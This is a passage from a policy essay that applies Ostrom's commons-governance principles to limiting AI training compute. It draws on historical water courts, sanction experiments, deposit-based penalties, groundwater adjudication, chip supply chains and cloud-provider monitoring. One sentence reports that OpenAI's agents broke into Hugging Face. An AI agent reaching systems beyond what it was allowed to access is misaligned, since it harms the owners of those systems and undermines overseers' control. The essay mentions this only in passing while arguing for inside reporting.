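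If a chip is missing from the register, the total will leave out its work, although the cryptographic proof will still be valid. So cryptography reduces how much people have to reveal, but someone still has to look for unregistered chips through sales records, electricity use and informants.

Proofs of this kind would also let rivals do the monitoring. Reuters reports that developers worry about embedded evaluators carrying secrets to competitors, and that the measures under discussion include having company employees observe the evaluators at work. A rival that checks a proof learns no secrets, so the developer doesn't have that reason to keep it out. Much like the next farmer on the canal, the rival has the strongest motive to check and could do so every week with almost no effort.

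Decentralists still have good reason to object. A list of everyone who owns powerful chips would help a government that wanted to seize the chips or punish its critics. Detailed workload records could expose a company's plans or a scientist's unpublished research. And a system built for a few giant clusters would spread to smaller ones each time someone lowered the threshold.

Designs that reveal only compliance deal well with the second worry, since nobody outside has to see the workload. They deal less well with the first, because monitors need some list of chips to confirm that every chip is accounted for. Several bodies could each hold part of an encrypted list, so that none of them could read it alone. These designs do nothing about the third worry, which depends on who can lower the threshold. Chip makers would also gain power, because whoever issues the signing keys decides whose signatures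 count. They would gain even more if chips needed permission to run.

The intrusion seems modest for very large clusters. Their owners are few and mostly well known, they already cannot hide the buildings, and a monthly proof would reveal less about them than an inspector's visit. The objection to intrusion is much stronger for a cluster of 16 H100s, because registration would cover many more people who are doing nothing dangerous.

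Narrow proofs have their own drawback because they cover only the question someone thought to ask. A perfect proof that OpenAI had stayed within a compute limit would not have revealed that its agents broke into Hugging Face. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that outside researchers need to interview employees because employees help them find their blind spots. Even with good cryptography, a limit would still need people inside AI companies who can notice something odd and are free to report it.

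Monitoring also works better when it catches violations early. A farmer who sees his neighbour stealing water can shut the gate while most of it is still in the canal, but an audit that begins after a training run has ended can only establish that the model exists. Weekly proofs would expose a violation much sooner. If a developer planned to spread a forbidden run evenly over 12 weeks, the first missing or invalid proof would come about a twelfth of the way through.

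## Graduated sanctions and one-time catastrophes

When a developer's weekly proof is missing or invalid, its monitors must decide how to respond. Commons that lasted usually started with light penalties. A first offender paid a small fine or handed the guard some sake, and the village kept its harsh penalties for repeat offenders.

### Why first fines were small

Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the commons*, explained this with an idea that the political scientist Margaret Levi had applied to taxpayers. Most people choose to pay their taxes because they expect others to pay and know that the state can force those who don't. Levi called this quasi-voluntary compliance, and Ostrom thought that farmers and herders obeyed their own rules for similar reasons.

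Catching such people solves most of the problem. It ends the breach, and the village can often recover whatever the offender took. He learns that others who break the rule will probably be caught, so he has less reason to feel foolish for obeying it. He also loses some of his reputation, since the guard will tell everyone. A heavy fine would add little, and if he broke the rule because his crop was dying, it might turn a loyal member bitter.

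Some game theorists had modelled cooperation as much more fragile. In their models, a single breach makes everyone else stop cooperating for good, and fear of this keeps people from breaking the rules. Ostrom found nobody who behaved this way in her fieldwork. A community that did would lose its pasture the first time somebody made a mistake.

Mistakes are common because even simple rules are ambiguous. Ostrom's example is a rule that each irrigator must send one person for one day to help clean the canals. People can argue about whether a nine-year-old counts as a person, or four hours as a day. A limit on training compute would raise similar questions. A developer may abandon a run halfway and start again, or use an older model to write training text for a new one, and people could honestly disagree about whether the extra computation counts toward the limit.

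Sometimes the rule itself is wrong. In the Japanese village of Hirano, a guard patrolling the closed commons came upon 30 people cutting poles, including the heads of some leading households. They needed the poles to support their vegetables and thought the headman had set the opening date too late. The village fined them a donation to the school instead of the usual sake, which upheld the rule while more or less conceding that the offenders had a point. The village also had stronger penalties available. It could confiscate violators' illegal harvest, tools and horses, charge a fine ranging from very low to extremely high to return the tools and horses, and ostracize or banish the worst offenders.

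### Valencia's water court and the record of fines

In Valencia, settling a dispute takes so little time and money that it is worth a farmer's while to complain about a small theft. The presiding officer of the water court questions the parties and anyone else who knows something, in front of a crowd and without lawyers. The elected canal officials then decide on the spot, without the official whose own canal is involved. The court records its decision but not the proceedings. Farmers in medieval Valencia were ready to fight over water, so it helped that nobody had to wait much more than a week for a ruling.

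The best record of actual penalties is Castellón's books of fines, the source of Ostrom's theft rate of 0.8 percent. They list 441 fines for 1443 and 499 for 1486. About 42 percent were for taking water illegally, and the rest were for harming others, for example by flooding a road. The rules allowed heavy fines, but farmers paid "a few pennies at the most", depending on the offence, the state of the economy and probably what they could afford. The accuser kept a third of the fine and the official in charge got the rest.

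These fines were small, but it is less clear that they were graduated. About a third of the people who paid a fine in a given year paid more than one, and 12 percent of that group committed more than five offences. Donna and Espín-Sánchez (2019) point out in *Water Theft As Social Insurance* that none of the repeat offenders received a large punishment. In Mula, a town in the neighbouring region of Murcia, they read the notes of every water trial from 1851 to 1948 and found better evidence of graduation.

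| | Castellón, 1443 and 1486 | Mula, 1851–1948 |
|---|---|---|
| Irrigators | About 1,000 | About 500 |
| Recorded cases | 940 fines in two years | 175 convictions in 97 years |
| Estimated theft rate | 0.8 percent | 0.008 percent |
| Usual fine | A few pennies | About a day's wage |
| Repeat offenders | About a third of those who paid fines in a year | 7 cases |
| Larger fines for repeat offenders | No large ones | Yes |

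Both theft rates are low, although they are not really comparable, because one counts the fines in a guard's book and the other counts convictions after a trial.

Mula sold its water for cash at a weekly auction. A poor farmer who ran out of money in a dry month could either let his fruit trees wither or open the gate illegally. If he stole, he would probably get caught, and the judges would make him pay for the water plus a fine. In August 1906 they fined several men two pesetas each because it was their first offence, and warned them that the next fine would be larger. The maximum was 25 pesetas, about a week's wage. Defendants with the honorific title Don, who were usually rich and rarely needed to steal, paid more.

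Donna and Espín-Sánchez interpret this leniency as insurance. A farmer could save his trees in an emergency at little cost, but the court would be harsher the next time, so he had a reason not to waste the chance. This is plausible, but seven repeat cases are too few to prove it. The threat of harsher punishment may have deterred farmers, or few may have needed to steal twice. Judges had to own water rights, which most farmers in Mula lacked, so this was less of a farmers' court than Valencia's.

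The insurance argument would work badly for AI because, if falling behind counted as an emergency, every developer except the leader would qualify. A developer can also claim at any time that a rival is about to overtake it, whereas everyone in a valley can see whether there is a drought.

Historians have also been revising the Spanish evidence. Peris-Albentosa (2015), in *Las huertas valencianas*, compares Ostrom's account and two older ones she relied on with the many studies published since the 1980s, and argues that all three need updating.

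### Fines in the laboratory

In field studies, it is hard to separate the effect of fines from the effect of people knowing and talking to one another. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, separated them by using the token game described earlier to test agreements alone, fines alone, and a single discussion followed by fines. The title refers to Thomas Hobbes's claim that covenants without the sword are but words.

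To make fines possible, the experimenters showed everyone how much each player had put into the shared fund. A player could then pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to take between 10 and 80 cents from another. Players fined each other often, and more often when it cost less, although standard theory predicted that nobody would pay to punish, just as it predicted that nobody would monitor. Ostrom gives the results for the version with 25 tokens, including those for a later set of groups that could design their own fines.

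| Condition | Share of the maximum yield | Broken agreements |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion and no fines | −3 percent | – |
| Discussion before every round, no fines | 62 percent | 13 percent |
| Fines, no discussion | 39 percent, but fees and fines cancelled the gain | – |
| One discussion, then fines | 85 percent, or 69 percent after fees and fines | – |
| Groups that chose their own agreement and fines | 93 percent | 4 percent |
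| Groups that had this choice but made no agreement | 56 percent | 42 percent |

Fines alone barely helped, because groups earned more from the fund but spent the gain on punishing each other. Some players who had been fined also took what Ostrom calls "blind revenge" by fining whoever had put in least, guessing that such a careful player must have punished them. Groups that had fines and one discussion beforehand did much better, although after costs they were only slightly ahead of groups that talked before every round and had no fines.

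The groups that designed their own fines earned close to the maximum. They set fines of 10 cents to a dollar and seldom needed to impose them. This is the result most favourable to Ostrom's theory, but it rests on six groups of experienced players. Four made an agreement and two did not, and the four may have been more cooperative to begin with.

Later experiments give stronger support to discussion than to fines. In a 2010 study co-authored by Ostrom, players gathered tokens on a shared computer screen. The main finding is in the title of the press account, *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010). In *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, Cason and Gangadharan (2016) found that letting players punish each other did not raise cooperation or yield, whether or not they could also make agreements. They also found that the agreements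 themselves worked significantly better.

Punishment can even fall on the wrong people. In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter published results from a similar game, played in 16 cities, in which players contribute to a common project. Some players in every city paid to punish those who contributed little. But in several cities, including Athens and Muscat, players also often punished people who had contributed more than they had, and the chance to punish did little to increase cooperation there. Punishment of high contributors was more common where the rule of law and norms of civic cooperation were weak. AI developers in rival countries have few shared norms and no common court, and each would benefit if a competitor were punished, whether or not the competitor deserved it.

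A court is therefore better placed to impose penalties than the developers themselves. In Castellón in 1486, one man accused others of theft five times and was himself accused 13 times, mostly as part of a feud between two families. If the families could have imposed fines themselves, they could have kept fining each other.

None of these experiments compared a rising scale of fines with a flat one, and the field evidence is mixed. Graduated sanctions did poorly in the case-by-case count by Cox and colleagues but better in the combinations that Baggio and colleagues examined. Forsman, De Moor and colleagues (2021) studied historical Dutch commons and found more rules about sanctions early in a common's life than later. They concluded that sanctions might help to establish a commons but were not key to its survival. But later members may have had less need to write such rules because the old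 ones were still in force. Historians have found that commoners who were free to govern themselves used fewer sanctions and kept graduated ones mostly for immediate threats to the resource.

### A ladder of penalties for compute

If a group of AI developers agreed on a compute limit and wanted to enforce it in Ostrom's way, they would need penalties that start out mild enough to barely affect an honest developer and increase until they are severe enough to stop a dishonest one.

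| Step | Who could impose it | Closest existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Private warning | A council of members, or their evaluators | Evaluators raise concerns with developers, but there is no agreed limit to enforce |
| Publication | Evaluators or the council | Transluce has promised to report which requests for access OpenAI refuses |
| Loss of part of a deposit | Several trustees, or a program on a blockchain | Common on blockchains, but AI developers do not appear to have posted any |
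| Exclusion from shared services | The other members | Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its models, in a dispute over terms of use |
| Refusal of cloud computing or chips | Suppliers or governments | The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, on security grounds |

Pieces of every step exist, but nobody has combined them or tied them to a limit on training. The last two rows list penalties imposed for other reasons.

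A deposit avoids the problem of collecting a fine. A village can collect from a farmer because he lives there, but a council of developers would struggle to collect from a company abroad that refused to pay. If the company has paid in advance, the council only has to keep the money. To stop any one body from abusing this power, the members could appoint nine trustees in different countries and require five of them to agree before anyone withdrew money from a deposit.

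Blockchains have used deposits like this for years. To run a validator, a computer that helps confirm transactions on Ethereum, its owner must lock up at least 32 ether. A validator that signs two contradictory statements about the ledger automatically loses part of its deposit. The loss is small if only one validator does this, which suggests an accident. If validators holding a third of all deposits do it at about the same time, which looks more like an attack, they can lose everything. Decentralists already accept this graduated sanction, which doesn't depend on an official who could be bribed.

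Such a program can only punish a breach it can detect. Two contradictory signatures prove the offence by themselves, and a missing weekly proof would be almost as easy to check. A warehouse of unregistered chips would not show up in the program's records, so somebody would have to find it and convince a court. Castellón's practice of giving the accuser a third of the fine might help. A third of even a $15 million penalty is $5 million, which would offset much of what an employee risks by reporting an employer. The reward would also tempt people to make false accusations, so the court would have to penalize those too.

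Exclusion works only if members have something to lose, which might be shared warnings about cyberattacks, joint safety tests, or insurance against lawsuits. But the strongest developers, whom a limit most has to bind, need such services least. Similarly, expulsion from a harbour would not have deterred the roving fishing fleets that Ostrom described, because they were about to leave anyway.

Every large developer needs chips, so refusing to sell them is a much more serious threat. It is also the hardest penalty to reconcile with decentralist principles, because a single chip maker could use it against anyone. Requiring the trustees or a court to approve each refusal would help. But suppliers that jointly refuse a customer may break competition law, so a private group probably couldn't use this penalty without a government's permission.

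### What a penalty has to outweigh

The usual economic theory of punishment comes from the economist Gary Becker. Someone who cares only about money will obey a rule if

chance of detection × loss if caught > gain from the breach

Suppose that each developer has posted a deposit of $50 million, that membership is worth another $100 million to it, and that monitors detect 60 percent of breaches. A developer that would lose everything if caught has an expected loss of

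0.6 × $150 million = $90 million

so the threat deters any breach worth less than that. If a first offender loses only a tenth of the total, the expected loss falls to $9 million. The table adds a middle step and a higher rate of detection.

| Penalty | Loss if caught | Deters gains below (60 percent detection) | Deters gains below (95 percent detection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | $15 million | $9 million | $14 million |
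| One half | $75 million | $45 million | $71 million |
| All of it | $150 million | $90 million | $143 million |

These invented numbers are probably too small for the leading developers. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars might value a decisive lead over its rivals at $1 billion or much more. If the chance of detection were 60 percent, the company would have to face a loss of about $1.7 billion to be deterred from seeking a $1 billion gain. Better monitoring alone wouldn't be enough, because even if detection were certain, the expected penalty would be only $150 million.

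It may seem strange, then, that a few pennies were enough in Castellón. Part of the explanation may be that commons often took back the stolen goods as well. If they do, the offender keeps his gain only when nobody catches him, and with a detection rate of p the fine needs to satisfy

fine > gain × (1 − p) ÷ p

If 95 percent of violations are detected, a fine of just over 5 percent of the gain is enough to deter them. At 60 percent detection the fine has to be two thirds of the gain, and at 10 percent it has to be nine times the gain. Small fines therefore make sense where neighbours are watching and offenders cannot keep what they took.

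Members of a compute agreement could copy this by making an offender delete the forbidden model. If that removed the whole gain, the full $150 million penalty would deter breaches worth up to $225 million instead of $90 million. But deleting a model is less final than taking back a cartload of timber. The developer may have hidden a copy or already released the model, and its researchers will remember what they learned.

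Leniency can also deter people indirectly, as Donna and Espín-Sánchez argue for Mula. Suppose that a developer with a clean record expects another opportunity to cheat later, worth $40 million. As a first offender it would face an expected penalty of $9 million, so the opportunity is worth $31 million to it. After a conviction it would face the full penalty, and an expected loss of $90 million would put it off. Getting caught now would therefore cost it both the $15 million penalty and the $31 million opportunity. The first penalty would then deter gains of up to

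0.6 × ($15 million + $31 million) = $27.6 million

which is three times as much as before. This depends on the developer wanting to cheat again, so it has no effect on one that needs to break the limit only once.

A developer that broke a public promise might also lose staff and customers, which would add to the financial penalty. Fear that a less careful rival will get there first would weaken the deterrent, and no deposit is likely to outweigh that fear if the developer believes its own survival is at stake.

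### When the first breach may be irreversible

Graduated sanctions become severe only after a second offence, and often a third. Suppose a developer loses its chip supply the third time it is caught. If each breach has a 60 percent chance of being detected, a developer that keeps cheating will complete an average of five breaches by then. That many thefts of water would be a nuisance, but each forbidden training run carries its own chance of catastrophe, and the world may not be able to withstand five.

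Starting with the harshest penalty does not solve this. Forfeiting a deposit would do little to make up for a catastrophe, and a company can't lose more than it owns, however much damage it does. A developer that is confident in its safety work will also leave a catastrophe out of its calculations, because it doesn't expect one. Punishment is therefore better at deterring people who know they are doing something dangerous than people who mistakenly think it is safe.

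Harsh first penalties would also fall on honest developers. Suppose that 20 developers each submit a weekly proof and that 1 percent of honest proofs fail because of a software fault. The system would produce about ten false alarms a year, and each developer would have a 41 percent chance of at least one. Few companies would join an agreement under which a software fault could cost them $150 million.

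Garrido-Merchán applies graduated sanctions to AI almost unchanged, with penalties proportionate to the seriousness and context of an offence. This is reasonable for the institutions he studies, such as data cooperatives, where one member's misconduct does limited harm. Graduated sanctions are not enough for a limit meant to prevent catastrophes, because such a limit has to stop the first breach, as the nightly patrols in Shiwa did.

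A good reply to this objection is that a forbidden training run is rarely a developer's first breach. The developer has to acquire chips before the run, then hide them or explain its missing proofs during the run. These smaller breaches are not catastrophic in themselves, so a community can punish them lightly at first, learn who keeps committing them, and become severe before anything irreversible happens. The penalty can also depend on the type of breach, so that a serious one skips the lower steps.

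| Breach | Could it be an honest mistake? | First response |
|---|---|---|
| A late report or proof | Easily | A warning |
| A few chips missing from the register | Often | Publication, and a small part of the deposit if nobody corrects it |
| Refusing an evaluator the promised access | Seldom | A large part of the deposit |
| Starting a run above the limit | Hardly ever | Stop the run first, then decide on the full penalty |

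Frequent checks make this approach stronger than it looks. If a forbidden run takes 12 weeks and monitors have an independent 20 percent chance of noticing something each week, the chance that they notice before the end is

1 − 0.8¹² ≈ 0.93

or 93 percent. The weeks may not be independent, however. A trick that fools the monitors in the first week may well fool them in the twelfth, and then the chance stays close to 20 percent.

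Stopping a run before anyone has proved a breach requires a court as fast as Valencia's. If a cluster has 100,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour each, a week of standing idle costs about $34 million. A developer might accept that risk in return for a quick hearing, but it would fight any rule that allowed a year's wait, which would cost it more than $1.7 billion. Valencia's court records its decisions but not its proceedings, which would suit companies with secrets to protect. Its choice of judges is harder to copy, because a rival developer serving as a judge would gain from every day the cluster stood idle. The court would therefore need a majority of judges with no stake in either company.

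The reply has weaknesses too. A developer that carefully plans a single violation can have a clean record until the day it starts. A run can also be dangerous while staying below the compute limit, if the members have set the limit too high. Graduated sanctions work best at correcting developers that are careless or testing how much they can get away with. Such developers may be the majority, but people who fear a catastrophe worry more about the others.

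### Two promises from 2026

The main commitments AI companies have made so far do not carry even the first sanction on such a ladder. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the promise in a rewritten safety policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic lost no deposit or supplier, and the main consequence was criticism.

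This would probably not have surprised Ostrom. The farmers she studied promised to follow the rules as long as most of the others did, and they could check by looking up the canal. Anthropic had made its promise largely alone, with no way to make its rivals do the same. Its new condition differs from the farmers' because it depends on the developer being ahead, not on what others have agreed to do, so if two equally advanced leading developers both adopted it, neither would pause.

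Six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026, promising internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although President Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Trump also said he would name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he put Jay Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". The accord sets no limit on compute and gives an overseer no penalty to impose, though he may be able to embarrass a company that ignores it.

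Promises of this kind have some value. Players in the token game kept unenforced agreements in 87 percent of their decisions, and a public promise at least gives staff and journalists a commitment to cite. But those players stood to gain only a few dollars by cheating, so the result may not hold when the gains are larger.

Anthropic's change of policy also exposes a gap in the ladder of sanctions. The company rewrote its rule openly, which is better than breaking it in secret but has the same effect on the limit. A penalty for breaches is of little use if a developer can resign from the agreement the day before it starts a forbidden run. Members could require two years' notice to leave, continue inspections during that time, and hold the developer's deposit until the notice ran out. A developer that changed its mind would then have to comply for another two years or lose its deposit.

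## Nested layers of authority and the state behind them

A developer that has promised two years' notice and a deposit can try to break both promises unless a court will enforce the agreement. Many of the communities Ostrom studied had such a court above them, or a government that recognized their rules. Her principle of nested layers covers these higher bodies and draws on a theory of government that her husband, the political scientist Vincent Ostrom, began developing three decades earlier.

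### Many centres under one set of rules

American reformers of the 1960s complained that metropolitan areas were a chaos of overlapping towns, counties and special districts, and wanted to merge these governments. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) called the reformers' ideal, a political system with a single dominant centre, "Gargantua". They called the existing arrangement polycentric, meaning that it had many formally independent centres of decision. The term left open how well the centres worked together, because that had to be studied case by case. McGinnis, a later scholar, leaves good order out of his definition for the same reason.

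They argued against merging because the best size of government depends on the service. A small town may patrol its own streets well but have too few murders to justify a crime laboratory. Elinor Ostrom's team tested the idea on police departments, starting in Indianapolis and later using a survey of citizens in 109 cities. Aligica and Tarko (2012) report in *Polycentricity* that areas with a mixture of small, medium and large departments generally did better than cities with only one or two large ones. This is good evidence against merging everything, but it may apply less well to AI, because a bad police department mostly harms its own town, while the harm from a bad AI developer might spread much further.

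In *Polycentricity*, Vincent Ostrom (1972) admitted that the 1961 article had neglected the general system of rules within which the centres deal with one another. In his later account, many officials have limited and fairly independent powers to make, enforce and change rules, and no office has a final monopoly on the legitimate use of force. But somebody must still be able to impose penalties, because laws don't enforce themselves.

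Aligica and Tarko's test for a polycentric order requires many centres that can put their own ideas into practice, some independence for each layer from the one above, and shared rules that the participants find useful. Two gangs that fight over a city are independent decision centres, but they have no common rules, so the city is not polycentric. A peaceful community without a state can qualify, because its rules work even though no single body enforces them. The theory therefore doesn't strictly require a state, but it does require rules that somebody upholds.

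By this test, AI developers are polycentric in most of their business, where contract and property law apply. They are not polycentric in how much dangerous computing they do, because each developer decides that separately and no shared limit applies.

Another advantage claimed for polycentric governance is that each centre can try its own methods, while the others copy what works and avoid what fails. This is a good way to improve police patrols, but a failed experiment with dangerous AI could be catastrophic. Experimenting with AI would be safe only if every centre had to respect a minimum standard. Developers could then try different ways of staying within a compute limit, but could not choose whether to have one.

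### The pumping race in Raymond Basin

Southern California, where Elinor Ostrom began her research on commons in the 1960s, is the best place to see what the shared rules require. Raymond Basin is a 40-square-mile bowl of sand and gravel beneath Pasadena and its neighbours. Cities, water companies and a cemetery pumped water from it, and nobody knew how much they could safely take. Between 1922 and 1937, the water level at Pasadena's wells fell by more than 100 feet.

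According to *History of The Raymond Basin Adjudication* (Brick, 2012), Pasadena called the pumpers together in 1935 but got little cooperation. The city could have ended the overpumping alone only by halving its own production and buying much more expensive Colorado River water while its neighbours kept using cheap groundwater. It went to court instead. *Dividing the Waters* (Blomquist, 1992) gives a detailed account. Quantities are in acre-feet, each enough water to cover an acre to a depth of one foot, or about 1,230 cubic metres.

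1. **Lawsuit.** On 23 September 1937 Pasadena sued the city of Alhambra and other large pumpers. The judge made it name everyone who took more than 100 acre-feet a year, which came to 30 defendants.
2. **Shared measurement.** In 1939 the court asked a state agency to study the basin, at the request of 20 of the parties, who had to pay the bill of about $53,000. The agency put the safe yield at 21,900 acre-feet a year and the amount that people were taking or claiming at 29,400.
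3. **Negotiated cuts.** A committee of seven lawyers and engineers worked out a settlement in which everyone gave up about a third of their established pumping. Nearly all the parties had accepted it by November 1943.
4. **Decree.** The judge signed the settlement into a judgment on 23 December 1944. It also bound the one remaining holdout, a water company that had pumped more than 800 acre-feet in 1937 and now had a right to 359. The company appealed and won, but in 1949 the California Supreme Court restored the judgment.
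5. **Watermaster.** The state agency became the watermaster, the official who checks everyone's pumping and reports it to all the others. The state and the pumpers each paid half the cost.

The pumpers who had refused to cooperate in 1935 agreed to large cuts eight years later. Blomquist argues that they agreed because the lawsuit had changed what would happen if talks failed. Before the lawsuit, the pumping race would have continued, which suited anyone who hoped to outlast the others. Afterwards, the dispute would have gone to trial, and the law was so unsettled that many pumpers could have kept all their water or lost all of it.

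Suppose a company with 900 acre-feet thought it was equally likely to keep all of its water or lose all of it at trial. A trial would leave it with 450 acre-feet on average, while the settlement guaranteed 600. The company would have to be more than two-thirds sure of complete victory to prefer a trial, even before counting legal fees. Settlement was also easier because the shared study made it impossible to keep claiming that the basin was fine, and because one lawyer represented 16 of the parties.

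The limit then held, and in more than 45 years the court never had to punish anyone for overpumping. A pumper could exceed its right by 20 percent in one year if it made up the difference later, and the watermaster was patient with towns that had no other supply. The court could also adjust the limit, and it raised the total to 30,622 acre-feet in 1955 after a new study. When a study in 2007 found that the main part of the basin was losing water again, the pumpers there agreed to give up 30 percent of their allocations over five years.

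### What the pumpers could not do alone

Cutting back was not enough, because the towns were growing and needed water from elsewhere. Closer to the coast, seawater was also seeping into the wells. Private associations of pumpers could discuss these problems but couldn't tax anyone to pay for a solution.

So the pumpers created new public bodies under state law. *The Evolution and Performance of Groundwater Management Institutions in Southern California* (Blomquist, 1992) describes how West Basin, on the coast, and Central Basin, just inland, formed water districts to buy imported water. They also set up a joint district that taxed all pumping to pay for replenishing the groundwater and for a line of injection wells to keep seawater out. Courts limited pumping in West Basin in 1961 and in Central Basin in 1965.

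Both basins depended on water flowing underground from the San Gabriel Valley. In January 1955 Central Basin's association invited the upstream users to talks, and they formed their own association, which California WaterBlog's *the hard work of sustainable groundwater management* (2015) describes. Ten years later a court judgment guaranteed the downstream users a minimum flow each year, under a watermaster with representatives from both sides. In this nested arrangement, water users in each basin ran their own affairs, and a small joint body handled the river that connects the basins.

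| Task | What the users did | What courts, agencies or statutes did |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing everyone in | Pasadena sued | The court made every large pumper a party |
| Measuring the basin | Paid for the study | A state agency carried it out |
| Sharing out the cuts | Negotiated the formula | The courts accepted a new legal doctrine to allow it |
| Binding the holdout | – | The judgment applied to it anyway |
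| Monitoring | Metered their own wells, and ran the watermaster board from 1984 | A state agency was watermaster for the first 40 years |
| Paying for other water | Formed and governed the districts | State law gave the districts power to tax |

Inkstain's *Losing the groundwater pumping race to the bottom* (2014) quotes Ostrom's summary, in which the first steps came "in the shadow of a court order" but the participants imposed the limits on themselves. Both parts are true. The phrase "without a central authority" fits Raymond Basin in the sense that no official decided how much each town could pump, but a court could still compel a town to join. It took a supreme court to bind the last holdout, which had less than 2 percent of the water rights.

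The case still gives decentralists some support. The court acted only because a user asked it to, and it adopted the users' own plan. An appeal court disagreed with the trial judge and a higher court overruled the appeal court, so the state itself had several centres of authority. Blomquist argues that a single statewide programme would have done worse because the basins differed too much for one programme to fit them all. He counts seven southern California basins that users managed successfully by different methods, without ever having to penalize anyone. In an eighth, along the Mojave River, ten years of attempts to settle pumping rights ended in failure and bitterness.

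Seven of the eight basins succeeded, but all eight had the same state's laws behind them, and users in the seven could replace the groundwater they gave up. In 1990 the towns of Raymond Basin pumped 30,459 acre-feet and imported 35,901. The limit made water more expensive, but no one had to go without. A developer that gives up a large training run has no equivalent of water imported from the Colorado River, except perhaps better methods that get more from the same compute.

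Sharing cuts in proportion to past use also rewards increasing use before the cuts begin. Blomquist noticed that pumpers in other basins who expected a similar settlement pumped more to enlarge their future share. AI developers could do the same. Suppose two developers each use 100 units of compute and a limit of 150 is coming. If neither changes its use, each will get 75. If one doubles its use to 200 first, it will get 100 and the other 50. Announcing a compute limit in advance could therefore set off the race it was meant to prevent, unless shares are based on use in a year that has already passed.

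### The same layers for compute

A polycentric limit on compute would give each layer the jobs that suit its scale.

| Layer | What it could do | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre operator | Meter its chips and stop a run | A reason to restrain its own business |
| Cloud provider | Know its customers, notice large runs and cut off access | Any view of developers that own their chips |
| Industry body | Agree on a limit, check proofs and impose small penalties | Power over non-members, and legal safety |
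| State | Bind holdouts and control suppliers | Power over foreign developers |
| International agreement | Set equal limits for rival states and let them check one another | A court that every state must obey |

The industry layer already has an organization, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, but they have not given it power to limit anyone's training. It resembles the water associations before the lawsuit, when the pumpers could meet but could not impose binding rules on one another.

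The gap in authority is worst at the international layer. *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* argues that cooperation has the same underlying logic among states as among villagers, and that a global regime won't last if it undermines the local cooperation it relies on. That seems right, but Pasadena could force Alhambra into court, and no country can do that to another because the International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. If talks on compute fail, the race continues, which was the situation in Raymond Basin in 1935.

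Even inside one country, it is unclear who could bring the lawsuit. Pasadena could sue because it owned water rights that its neighbours' pumping was reducing, but nobody has a recognized right to be free from the risk of someone else's training run, at least until it causes harm. A legislature could create such a right and let rival developers or ordinary citizens enforce it. Starting this way would be more decentralized than founding an agency, though judges would have to decide which risks were unreasonable.

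### The centre in the chip supply

Nearly everyone in the compute industry depends on the same few suppliers, even though the industry has many formally independent centres. Nvidia's lead in chip design is the least secure, since Google and Amazon now design their own chips. But TSMC manufactures their chips as well as Nvidia's, using ASML's machines, and the German firm Zeiss makes the mirrors for those machines. The fast memory that AI chips need comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

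Dependence on the same chip suppliers could help AI developers govern themselves, much as the pumpers of Raymond Basin could check each other because every well drew on the same basin. If an agreement among developers could direct a few suppliers to stop serving a member that broke the limit, even the largest developer would fear the penalty. No single country has the whole supply chain, since its main firms are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Germany.

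The less hopeful interpretation is that the chain is already a point of capture. Aligica and Tarko list blocked entry, or monopoly, among the ways in which a polycentric order breaks down, and it takes many years and tens of billions of dollars to enter advanced chip making. Spreading the chain over several countries doesn't help much if each can stop supply alone. Suppose that four governments each have a 10 percent chance of abusing that power in the next decade, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them does is

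1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34

or 34 percent. Four separate vetoes are more dangerous to a buyer than one, unless the governments have to act together.

Recent history favours the second interpretation. The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China on security grounds in 2022. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip there in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and in December it offered to allow sales of the much stronger H200 for 25 percent. Whatever the merits of the sales, a government that charges for exceptions is using its control over chip exports for its own purposes. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20 and promoted domestic chips, which will weaken that control if it works. A community of users would have to get control over chip exports from Washington before it could use it to govern.

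### Cloud providers as guards

Cloud companies stand between the chip makers and most developers, so they might do some of the state's work. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes four roles for them: securing the systems they host, keeping records that regulators can consult, verifying what customers are doing, and enforcing the rules by cutting off violators. A provider can often recognize a large training run from the number of chips and the pattern of their use, without reading the customer's data. The Valencian ditch-riders similarly watched the gates and let the farmers decide what to grow.

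Little of this has become law. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report when one trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The executive order behind the AI part of the proposal ended a year later. In January 2025 the department issued a broad rule on chip exports that set security conditions for large data centres abroad, but abandoned it that May, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply. It instead issued guidance warning providers that they might need a licence if they knew a customer was training models for the Chinese military. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use of chips and sent it to the Senate. These measures are meant to keep China from getting compute, and none limits what an American developer may train.

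The cloud companies have also become less suited to the role. A monitor should be independent of the developers it monitors, but Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025, and Amazon and Google have invested billions in Anthropic. Some developers have their own data centres and need no intermediary. Heim and colleagues recognised this gap, which has since widened.

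Providers can act when they want to. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the *Guardian* reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said it had checked its own business records without reading the customer's data, which is how the record-keeping role is supposed to work. But journalists found the problem, and the *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the data elsewhere.

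### When an agreement to slow down is illegal

Ostrom's seventh principle is that outside governments leave users free to make their own rules. Garrido-Merchán interprets this for AI as legal recognition for trusts, cooperatives and similar bodies. For the largest developers, the bigger obstacle is competition law, which treats an agreement among rivals to produce less as a possible cartel. American companies can face criminal fines of up to $100 million, sometimes more, and anyone they harm can sue for three times the damage. The European Union can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover.

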